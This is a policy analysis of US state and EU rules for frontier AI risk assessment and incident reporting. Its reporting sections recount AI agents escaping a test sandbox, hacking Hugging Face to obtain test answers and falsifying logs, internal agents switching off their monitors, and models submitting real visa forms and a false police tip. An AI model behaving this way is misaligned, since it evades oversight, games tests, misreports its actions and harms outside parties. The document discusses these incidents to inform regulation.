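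An earlier draft from the New York State Senate dealt with misuse more directly. A developer had to describe how its tests would show whether people could misuse the model, modify it, run it with more computing power or combine it with other software in ways that increased the risk of critical harm. The draft attributed harm from other people's crimes to the developer only if the developer's activities had made the harm "substantially easier or more likely", which is close to a test of how much the model helped the criminal. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the bill as passed required the harm to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities. That wording is closer to the way courts decide whether a crime breaks the chain of causation.

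When Governor Hochul signed the bill in December 2025, she objected that it would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She had already agreed on changes with the legislature. Her objection was fair, because a developer could not tell from the bill how much risk was unreasonable. Lawmakers removed the ban, but they could have kept it and either defined "unreasonable" or let a regulator define it.

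The final act copies California's definition of catastrophic risk and covers the same ten subjects, but it is somewhat firmer because a developer must describe "in detail" how it handles them. The larger difference is that a new office in the Department of Financial Services can write rules and consider requiring more information from developers. The office may be able to demand fuller accounts of how a company tests for misuse, but it is not clear that it can decide how much risk a company may accept. Under a separate bill in the New York State Senate, developers would no longer be entirely free to set their own terms, because the office would have to set minimum standards for frameworks by July 2028 to prevent "unreasonable levels of catastrophic risk".

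From 2027, a large developer also may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without filing a disclosure statement and paying a share of the office's costs. This resembles a licence, but the statute requires the statement to include the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts, not what the model can do, though the office can ask for other information on the form.

### What Illinois auditors will check

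Illinois adopted the same definition in a bill that passed the state Senate 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0 (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*). Dunne (2026) suggests that the three states' laws look deliberately coordinated, with California covering transparency, New York adding an oversight office and Illinois adding audits.

Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor that a large developer hires each year must have access to people with technical expertise in frontier-model safety. The auditor and developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the result. The auditor sees unredacted documents, although the developer can require the auditor's staff to read them on site and can restrict note-taking. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a redacted copy of it and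 a summary of its findings.

The audit covers compliance with the act's rules on frameworks and disclosure. If a company promises in its framework that outside virologists will test every new model, and then skips that testing, the auditor should report a deviation. Skipping it is not a deviation if the framework never mentioned virologists, even if every other developer uses them. The law firm Akerman compares this approach to securities law, in which the state makes companies disclose information and leaves others to judge it.

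Auditors may still find more than missed steps, because they have to assess the company's internal controls in detail and check compliance with the ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk. An auditor who found that a company had published a reassuring summary of alarming test results would have to report it. But the company chooses and pays its auditor, as companies do for financial audits, so an auditor who wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient.

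### Europe's search for other risks

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act applies to general-purpose models with systemic risk. The act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if training it took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the American threshold, but the developer can contest the presumption. Developers must evaluate these models with up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing, and must assess and mitigate systemic risks from developing, releasing or using them.

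Independent experts wrote the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025. Its Safety and Security chapter sets out how a developer can comply with Article 55. Signing is voluntary. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the whole code in 2025, xAI signed only this chapter, and Meta refused to sign. A company that does not sign must still comply with Article 55 and show the Commission that its alternative means of compliance are adequate.

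A signatory must always consider four "specified systemic risks":

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents
- loss of human control over the model
- help with large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers

The developer then has to look for other risks in five broad areas set by the code: public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. It lists the risks its model might pose in each area, using sources such as research and past incidents with similar models. It studies where each risk comes from and how it could spread, and keeps those that fit the act's definition of systemic risk. Systemic risks are specific to the most capable models, could significantly affect the EU market and can spread widely through products built on a model.

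For each risk it keeps, the developer writes scenarios describing how the harm could happen. It tests the model, gathers other evidence and estimates, in numbers or words, how likely and how severe the harm would be. It also sets criteria for accepting the risk. For the four specified risks, these must include measurable tiers of capability, with at least one tier above what the model has reached. The developer allows a safety margin for uncertainty and goes ahead only if it judges the risks acceptable. Otherwise it must add safeguards, restrict the model or withhold it.

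Developers have to do more in Europe than under the American state laws, whose definitions list the disasters to consider. In Europe, they also have to explain how they looked for risks that the code does not name. For example, if tens of millions of people confided in a model that tended to reinforce delusions, its developer might have to treat damage to public mental health as a systemic risk. No state's definition would cover this harm unless it also came about through one of the three routes. The European definition also doesn't set a number of deaths or require the harm to come from a single incident.

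Car makers do a similar search under ISO 21448, but only within the driving conditions their system is meant for. An AI developer can't easily tell when it has searched enough, and it may fill its assessment with vague risks to be safe. The act covers only actual and foreseeable effects, so a developer that searched competently would have a strong defence if a danger emerged that nobody in the field had considered. Most individual crimes would also fall outside the definition. A shooting planned with a chatbot's help is foreseeable, but it would be hard to describe as a harm that spreads widely through the market.

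### One misuse under each law

When a developer plans to release a model that might help a novice make and spread a dangerous virus, its duties under different AI laws vary mainly in what happens if tests confirm the risk.

| Law | What the developer must do | Can it release the model if the risk is still high? |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Follow its own framework and publish a summary of its assessment | Yes, unless its framework rules this out |
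| New York's final RAISE Act | The same, with a more detailed framework | Yes, unless its framework rules this out |
| Illinois's act, from 2028 | The same, with a yearly audit | Yes, unless its framework rules this out |
| New York's 2025 bill, which never took effect | Write a safety protocol, keep repeatable test records and add safeguards | No, if the risk was unreasonable |
| EU AI Act, following the code | Write scenarios, test, estimate the risk and compare it with acceptance criteria | No, if the risk fails its criteria |

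In the American states, the developer would first check whether the danger met the definition. A contagious virus could easily exceed the threshold of 50 people hurt. Several companies have said they could not rule out that their models would help novices with biological weapons, so a competitor could hardly call the risk unforeseeable. The exclusion for public information would apply if the model merely repeated a textbook, but probably not if it diagnosed failed cell cultures as well as a virologist could.

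The developer would then apply its own threshold. Its framework might require filters and account checks once a model can give this kind of help, in which case leaving them out would break the law. But if the developer added the filters and found that they stopped only half of the dangerous requests, none of the three state laws would prohibit the release unless the framework did.

In the EU, biological weapons are on the compulsory list, so the developer would have to analyse the risk. It might write one scenario about a lone novice copying a known virus and another about a trained team making a virus spread more easily. It would test a version of the model that did not refuse harmful requests, then test the safeguards separately. The evidence might still be inconclusive, as it was in the Boston laboratory trial. The code's safety margin is meant for this situation, and a developer would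 be ignoring that margin if it dismissed the danger because a trial had found no clear effect.

European developers still choose their own acceptance criteria, as American developers choose their thresholds, but in Europe the Commission can challenge the choice. It can evaluate a model itself, require the developer to reduce a serious risk, and restrict or withdraw the model if necessary.

### Penalties

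| Instrument | Status | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Binding since 1 January 2026 | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | Binding from 1 January 2027 | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |
| Illinois's act | Binding in stages from 1 January 2027 | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |
| Article 55 of the AI Act | Binding since 2 August 2025, with fines since 2 August 2026 | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
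| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary | None of its own |
| White House accord of September 2026 | Voluntary | None |

For a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, the largest fine for one violation would be $1 million in California, or 0.005% of revenue, and could be $600 million in the EU. The earlier Senate draft in New York allowed much higher fines, of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The state penalties are so small for the largest companies that bad publicity may deter them more.

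The main civil penalties in all three states apply only to large developers, and only the state attorney general can sue for them. A frontier developer with revenue of $500 million or less breaks the law if it publishes no transparency report, but it does not face these penalties. Compliance does not protect a developer from other claims, because each act leaves existing legal duties in place. A person hurt by a model could still sue for negligence and use the developer's own framework as evidence of what the developer had foreseen.

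### Can Washington override the states?

No federal statute requires a developer to assess severe risks before releasing a model. The government cannot fine a company for breaking its promises in the September accord, and the accord does not replace the state laws.

President Trump has tried to curb those laws by executive order. In the order, he argues that state regulation will hold back innovation and leave companies, especially start-ups, facing 50 different sets of rules, according to UC Davis Graduate School of Management's *Trump's Proposed National AI Framework Faces Uphill Battle*. A president can't repeal state laws by executive order, so Trump has told the Justice Department to challenge them in court and asked Congress to override them.

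The argument about conflicting rules is stronger for AI law in general than for these three frontier laws. Goodwin's *Congress and State Lawmakers Are Racing to Keep Up With AI* (2026) counts more than 1,500 AI bills in state legislatures in 2026. But the three laws use the same definition of catastrophic risk and the same size thresholds, as Davis Wright Tremaine points out, so a developer can use much the same risk assessment for all of them. They differ mainly in audits, filings and deadlines. Few start-ups will earn more than $500 million a year, so the heaviest duties won't apply to most of them.

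By June 2026, Congress had begun to debate a bipartisan bill on frontier AI, according to Goodwin. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, suggests that the state laws could serve as a model for a federal law that replaces them. It found that the most demanding state bills had failed, while modest ones that resembled existing industry practice had become law. A federal law based on them would probably still require developers to assess the risks of weapons and autonomous attacks, and still let them choose their own thresholds.

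An override without a federal replacement would have a much larger effect. SB 53 states that it does not apply where federal law preempts it, so Californian developers could immediately lose their statutory duty to assess catastrophic risk. They would still have duties in Europe if they sold their models there, and might still face negligence suits at home, depending on how Congress worded the override.

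Illinois has also provided for a federal law that leaves the state acts in force. A developer may comply with a federal standard instead of the Illinois act, but only if that standard is substantially equivalent and includes independent audits.

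## What can developers be required to report?

A law can require developers to report attacks they didn't predict, but it has to cover the important ones. California's SB 53 failed to do this in the summer of 2026. After OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a state official said the attack was not serious enough for the law to require a report.

### The parts of a reporting duty

A law that required ladder makers to report falls would have to specify whether it covers every fall or only those that break a bone. It would also have to specify whether the deadline runs from the day the maker hears about a fall or the day it confirms that the ladder caused it. Lawmakers would then have to decide who receives the report, what it contains, who else may read it, and whether an employee can safely reveal a fall that the company is hiding.

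SB 53 and the EU's Code of Practice differ on most of these questions. Counsel Stack reproduces SB 53's section on reporting, and National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) summarises the incidents that section covers. Future of Life Institute (2025) outlines the Code's reporting terms.

| Part of the duty | California's SB 53 | EU Code of Practice |
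|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Tampering with or theft of model weights, loss of control, harm from a catastrophic risk, or a model deceiving its developer to get round controls | A serious incident in which the model played a direct or indirect part |
| Severity floor | Death or injury for the weights and loss of control, the catastrophic threshold for other harm, and a materially higher catastrophic risk for deception | Death, serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a serious cybersecurity breach |
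| What starts the clock | The developer discovers the incident | The developer learns that its model was involved |
| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for a cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for the rest |
| Recipient | The Office of Emergency Services, or the police or another suitable authority in the 24-hour cases | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
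| Content | The date, why the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use | A timeline, the harm and who suffered it, the chain of events, the model's part, the remedy and the root cause |
| Follow-up | Optional | Every 4 weeks until the incident is resolved, then a final report within 60 days |
| Confidentiality | Exempt from the state's public-records law | Officials must protect trade secrets and other confidential information |
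| Protection for staff | Employees in certain safety roles can sue over retaliation | The EU's general whistleblower directive |

New York's amended RAISE Act covers much the same incidents as SB 53 but gives developers 72 hours to report them to the new office in the Department of Financial Services. CalMatters describes Illinois's law as similar. Both states' reporting duties begin on 1 January 2027, so they did not apply to the incidents of 2026.

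California's form requires very little information. A developer could complete it in a paragraph without explaining what caused the incident or what the developer has done to prevent another. Sending more information later is optional.

SB 53 also normally covers misuse only if the harm is catastrophic, because a developer hasn't lost control of a model when a customer uses it to hurt people. The shooting at Tumbler Ridge, which killed eight people, would not have qualified. The 24-hour rule would not have required OpenAI to tell the police about the killer's account beforehand either, because it applies only once there is a critical safety incident. Under the Code, developers might have to report a similar shooting in Europe within ten days if a chatbot had contributed to it, but only after people had died.

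### Reports about internal use

SB 53 requires large developers to send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, even if no incident has occurred. Summaries are due every three months, unless the developer sets another reasonable schedule in writing. A company often uses its most capable model for months before releasing it to customers, so a law that applied only at release would miss that period.

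The office must restrict these summaries to staff who need to see them, so outsiders can't tell whether a company has filed any or was candid in those it filed. The Associated Press reports that OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 that agents it was using internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and switch monitoring off. A summary ought to include findings like this. If officials had received this one early, they could at least have asked what the company was doing about it.

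The quality of an internal-use summary depends on the assessment behind it. A developer that never considered whether its agents might disable their monitors would have nothing to report about that risk. The summary therefore tests the developer's foresight in a way that an incident report does not.

### Incidents the laws missed

The 2025 espionage campaign that used Claude ended before SB 53 took effect. The law would not have covered it anyway, because people directed the attack and the known harm was far below the catastrophic threshold. The EU's obligations were already in force. If the successful break-ins fell under EU jurisdiction, they would probably have counted as serious cybersecurity breaches under the Code, and Anthropic would have had five days to report them after learning of Claude's involvement. Anthropic detected the campaign in September 2025 and told the public in November.

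The Hugging Face attack began when OpenAI tested how well its models could hack, with the filters that normally stop them switched off. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, the test environment was connected to the outside only through a service that fetched software packages. The models found an unknown flaw in that service and moved from machine to machine until they reached one with internet access. They then targeted Hugging Face as a possible source of the answers to the test. Hugging Face counted more than 17,000 automated actions within hours, and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI linked it to the test.

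At a hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services said that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local. The attack did not count as a reportable loss of control because no one was injured. KQED adds that SB 53 expressly excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running, but the exclusion applies only to the deception category, and only to evaluations designed to make a model deceive its developer. OpenAI had designed a hacking test, and some of the agents falsified parts of their activity logs. A lawyer could reasonably argue that the falsification was a reportable deception, although the state would have to show that it revealed a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

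Press accounts from the day Newsom signed SB 53 overstated what companies would have to report. *Newsom signs AI transparency bill prioritizing safety* (Los Angeles Times, 2025) gave cyberattacks and unsafe behaviour by autonomous systems as examples, but the first well-known incident involving both did not qualify for reporting.

Anthropic's models provided smaller examples. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a model that was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website. It submitted 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August 2026. The department did not process any of them. Another model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip in July. Anthropic did not detect the tip until late September and told the police in early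 October.

None of the state laws treats events like these as incidents. The federal government has a wider definition, but following it is voluntary. Hoefer reports that in October 2026 the federal standards institute and two federal security agencies issued practices for handling incidents that occur while companies train and test advanced agents. The practices define a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take and that compromise its operator's controls. An incident can meet this definition even if it affects nobody outside the company.

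| Incident | SB 53 | EU Code | Voluntary federal practices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 espionage campaign | Not reportable, even if the law had been in force | Probably reportable within 5 days, if within the EU's reach | Not a control incident, because people directed it |
| July 2026 attack on Hugging Face | Not reportable, according to the state | Probably reportable within 5 days | A control incident |
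| July 2026 false tip to the police | Not reportable | Probably not reportable | Probably a control incident |

OpenAI notified EU authorities about the Hugging Face attack, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. If OpenAI first learned of its agents' part in the attack on 21 July, the day it announced their involvement, the Code's five-day deadline fell on 26 July. California's deadline would have been 5 August if the attack had qualified there, and New York's 72-hour deadline would have been 24 July.

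### When does a company discover an incident?

These dates depend on when the time limit for reporting starts. Mission Local reports that OpenAI detected irregular activity in May, two months before the attack. OpenAI let outside investigators examine only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, and they agreed not to study how well its safeguards had worked. The company may have had no reason in May to suspect anything as serious as the attack. But if "discovery" means being certain of what happened, a company can postpone the deadline by investigating slowly.

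A shorter deadline would have made little difference in the case of the false police tip either. Anthropic took roughly two months to notice the tip, then told the police within days or weeks. Cutting SB 53's deadline from 15 days to two could have shortened the delay by at most 13 days, and only if the law had covered the tip.

The Code deals with this more directly by requiring signatories to watch press reports, research and incident databases for signs that their models have caused harm, and to give users and other companies a clear way to report it. This duty matters even more for misuse, because criminals will try to hide it from the developer. Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, told *Transformer* that models' ability to help hackers had grown far faster than anyone's ability to detect and block such use.

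### How many reports have governments received?

The public doesn't know whether developers have filed any reports under California's SB 53. The state's Office of Emergency Services has to publish anonymised totals each year, starting in 2027. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". A lack of reports would not prove that companies were breaking the law, because hardly anything has met the law's threshold for reporting.

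More events fall below the threshold. NPR reports that California says in its November lawsuit that OpenAI admitted to the Attorney General's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The state says this is more than the company has disclosed publicly or outside researchers have found.

Public databases count a much broader range of problems. Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* (2026) gives the AI Incident Database's totals as 233 for 2024 and 362 for 2025, a rise of 55%. A separate count by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, has averaged more than 300 a month, a rate of over 3,600 a year and about ten times that of the other database. Because their definitions differ so much, a regulator can't use either series to predict how many reports a new law would produce. Some of the growth may also come from wider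 use of AI or more press interest in it.

### Proposals for change

OpenAI's leaders had opposed SB 1047, but in August 2026 the company said that SB 53 should "be amended to expand safeguards" (Chen, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, 2026). In September Newsom ordered his agencies to recommend how to do so. One item on his list was to redefine critical safety incidents to include loss of control such as the Hugging Face attack (Random Lengths News, *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”*, 2026).

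*AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond* came out on 18 November. Jason Goldman, Gillian Hadfield, Alondra Nelson and Rob Reich advised on it as outside experts. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) presents wider incident reporting as part of a package that includes state safety standards and emergency shutdowns. CalMatters reports that the deadline for reporting critical incidents would fall from 15 days to 48 hours, and that whistleblower protection would extend to contractors and former employees. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to work with the legislature to put "full incident reporting" into law.

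A 48-hour deadline is reasonable for a first notice but not for an explanation. Two days after announcing the attack, OpenAI could have named the company its agents had broken into, but it could hardly have explained why 700 of them had joined in. With this deadline, California would also need to require follow-up reports, as the EU already does, or it would get reports sooner but with less information.

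*Trust but Verify*, the Carnegie study published eight days before California's recommendations, focuses on making SB 53 work. Singer, Bateman and colleagues say California must ensure it receives enough information about serious incidents, and they treat sorting that information as one of the state's main early choices. Officials cannot check companies' claims if they never learn of the most revealing events.

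In its September brief, GovAI, a research organisation, recommends that mandatory reporting cover near misses and incidents during training, testing and internal use. It also recommends independent investigations of the most serious cases, rules on what data developers must keep, and checks that companies have fixed what went wrong. The EU would have to change its rules too, since it does not currently require an outside investigation or make developers routinely share lessons from incidents.

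Britain doesn't require AI developers to report incidents. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists this as one of ten gaps in the country's AI rules. The AI Security Institute depends on companies' cooperation, which doesn't guarantee that they will disclose incidents.

Most of the American proposals respond to agents acting on their own. Newsom's order named loss of control, and the federal practices expressly exclude actions directed by an attacker. If lawmakers widen SB 53 only that far, developers will have to report another attack like the Hugging Face one but not another espionage campaign. That would be odd, since these laws began partly as a response to misuse. Lawmakers could fix this by also covering any serious cyberattack in which a model provided substantial help, whoever directed it.

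### Would small reports bury serious ones?

The Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". An official who has to read 5,000 trivial reports may miss an important one.

The burden of reporting loss-of-control incidents looks manageable. Suppose ten developers each had 80 such incidents in a year, and each report took the two hours that NHTSA expects for a car crash. Together, the developers would spend 1,600 hours on reports, about a twelfth of the burden of NHTSA's crash-reporting scheme. An AI report might take much longer, because staff would have to reconstruct what an agent did from its logs. But even at 20 hours per report, the total would be 16,000 hours, still less than the burden of NHTSA's scheme.

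Misuse is harder to count. A popular chatbot may refuse thousands of dangerous requests a day, and requiring developers to report each one as a near miss would produce mostly useless reports. Car makers have a similar problem with complaints and warranty claims, and mostly send them to NHTSA as quarterly totals. AI developers could likewise report serious events individually and give counts of the rest, perhaps in the summaries they already send to California about internal use.

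Identifying near misses does take some judgement. The federal practices define one as an event that created a "reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk" of a control incident. This still requires foresight, but foresight is easier once something has happened. An engineer who finds that an agent obtained a password it should not have had can ask what it might have done next, without having to imagine the whole episode in advance.

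### Could reports help attackers?

A good incident report may explain how a model got past a safeguard or describe an unrepaired flaw. California therefore exempts the reports from its public-records law. Officials may share them with the legislature, the federal government and other state agencies, but must first "strongly consider" risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity and public safety. The yearly totals must leave out anything that would compromise any of the three.

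This reduces the danger but doesn't remove it. A government office that stores descriptions of unrepaired flaws is worth attacking, and the more agencies receive a report, the more places it can leak from. An initial notice could leave out the technical details and let officials inspect them on the company's premises. Illinois will allow developers to arrange this kind of on-site inspection for auditors.

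Secrecy also keeps developers from learning about hazards that others have found. If one company discovers that agents can escape through a service that fetches software, its competitors need to know before their own agents try it. Aviation's confidential scheme handles this by removing names and publishing the hazard. With only a few frontier developers, readers might easily guess which company filed an anonymous report, but competitors could still repair the flaw.

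### Could companies be punished for candour?

California's lawsuit draws on OpenAI's own disclosures, and other developers have presumably noticed. Hoefer points out that a candid report of what failed and what engineers knew at the time is as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to anyone trying to prevent the next incident.

The existing penalties may be too small to outweigh this fear. SB 53's maximum is $1 million per violation. If a company thought it had an even chance of hiding an incident, its expected fine for staying silent would be at most $500,000, and it might expect a frank report to cost far more in court. A company caught hiding an incident would also face other consequences, including a much worse lawsuit, but executives under pressure may underestimate them.

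IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* suggests a safe harbour, a rule that protects companies from legal liability arising from their reports. GovAI proposes testing such arrangements to encourage early reporting. A broad safe harbour would be bad for victims, because a reckless company could report promptly and avoid compensating the people it had hurt.

A narrower protection would stop plaintiffs from using the report itself as evidence but let them prove the same facts from logs, emails and witnesses. Drug law has a weaker protection, under which reporting a side effect does not count as admitting that the drug caused it. Aviation's protection for people who report their own mistakes excludes crimes and accidents. Neither arrangement would fully reassure an AI company, because a plaintiff can still learn from a report where to look for evidence.

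The fear of lawsuits is also a reason to make reporting compulsory. If disclosure is voluntary, a company that reports honestly takes on more legal risk than its competitors, who learn to disclose less.

### What would reporting cost small companies?

When SB 53 passed, the Chamber of Progress argued that it made developers spend time and money on "hypothetical risks rather than addressing actual, demonstrable harms", the Los Angeles Times reported. This is a fair description of risk assessments but a poor objection to incident reports, which are about things that have happened.

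Jacobs reports in *California becomes first state to require AI companies to disclose safety protocols* that the group also warned the law could discourage start-ups, and that the investor Andreessen Horowitz was concerned it would help the largest companies consolidate their power. SB 53's incident rule applies to every frontier developer, whatever its revenue. But a company counts as a frontier developer only if it trains a model with more than 10^26 operations, which few small firms can afford, and the form is short. A rule requiring monthly updates and a root-cause analysis would cost more, but only for a company that had suffered a serious incident.

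Other critics think the law covers too few models. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) cites an experiment from June 2026 as a cause for concern. Researchers at the University of Toronto showed that AI models anyone can download could power a computer worm that changes its strategy as it spreads. SB 53 encourages developers to report incidents with less advanced models but doesn't require it.

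Requiring developers to report incidents might not help much. The developer of a downloadable model can't see who is running it, so the first person to notice a worm will probably be a victim. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) envisages reports from companies, users, victims and others who know about an incident. California already accepts reports from the public, but its officials are only required to review those from developers.

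### Can the government make a company speak?

The First Amendment to the US Constitution limits the government's power to force people to speak, and companies have used it to challenge disclosure laws. Under the Supreme Court's decision in *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), courts are lenient when a law requires purely factual and uncontroversial information about a company's products or services. They are stricter when a law requires a company to state an opinion.

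In 2024 the federal appeals court that covers California ruled against parts of two state laws for this reason. One would have required social media companies to report how they define and handle subjects such as hate speech (*X Corp. v. Bonta*). The other would have required online services to assess the risk of exposing children to harmful material (*NetChoice v. Bonta*). Those assessments were for the Attorney General, not the public, so keeping reports confidential does not by itself make a reporting requirement constitutional.

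A duty to report incidents would probably survive a legal challenge, because the date of an attack and the name of the company attacked are facts, and car and drug makers have reported similar facts for decades. A duty to publish a summary of catastrophic risk is more vulnerable, because the developer has to predict what might happen and say how bad it would be. The state could answer that it is asking about the safety of a product, not anyone's views. If courts rejected that answer, they could strike down the duty to publish risk assessments and still uphold the duty to report incidents.

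### Too many regulators?

A single attack could soon require reports to California, New York, Illinois and the EU, each with its own form and deadline. Engineers who fill in these forms have less time to repair the system. All four require an account of what happened and when, so a developer could write one in time for the shortest deadline and adapt it for the others. Its lawyers would still have to work out during the emergency whether the event met each definition of a reportable incident.

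SB 53 partly solves this problem. The Office of Emergency Services may recognise a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting standards are at least substantially equivalent to its own. If a developer then chooses to follow the federal standard, breaking it violates California law, so even voluntary federal guidance could become binding on that developer. The October practices probably would not qualify as they stand, because they leave out misuse that causes a catastrophe, which SB 53 covers.

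Congress could set reporting requirements for the whole country. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a bill called FRONTIER that combines incident reporting and independent audits with limits on state laws in three areas. A single national report would be simpler. But states would be worse off if the federal threshold were as high as California's is now and they could no longer lower their own thresholds.

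### A duty that developers could meet

A reporting duty with the features below would not require developers to foresee every misuse, though each feature leaves questions for lawmakers to debate.

| Feature | What people still dispute |
|---|---|
| It applies to events that have happened, whether or not anyone predicted them | Whether to include near misses and events during testing |
| It covers serious misuse by people as well as models acting on their own | How much help a model must have given |
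| The clock starts once the developer has good reason to believe that an incident occurred | How hard the developer must look for incidents |
| The first notice is brief, and fuller reports follow | Whether the first deadline should be 48 hours, 72 hours or longer |
| Officials protect dangerous details and share the lessons | How much the public should see, and whether plaintiffs may use the reports |
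| Employees and contractors can report what the company hides | Who should investigate when they do |

It is difficult to decide when developers should have to report users who have not yet hurt anyone. British Columbia's lawsuit alleges that OpenAI failed to report the Tumbler Ridge killer's violent activity on ChatGPT, according to AFP's *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026). Requiring developers to report every violent conversation to the police would expose novelists, worried relatives and people in distress to investigation, and might stop some of them from asking for help. Limiting the requirement to credible and imminent threats would protect these users better, but OpenAI says the killer's conversations did not meet that standard.
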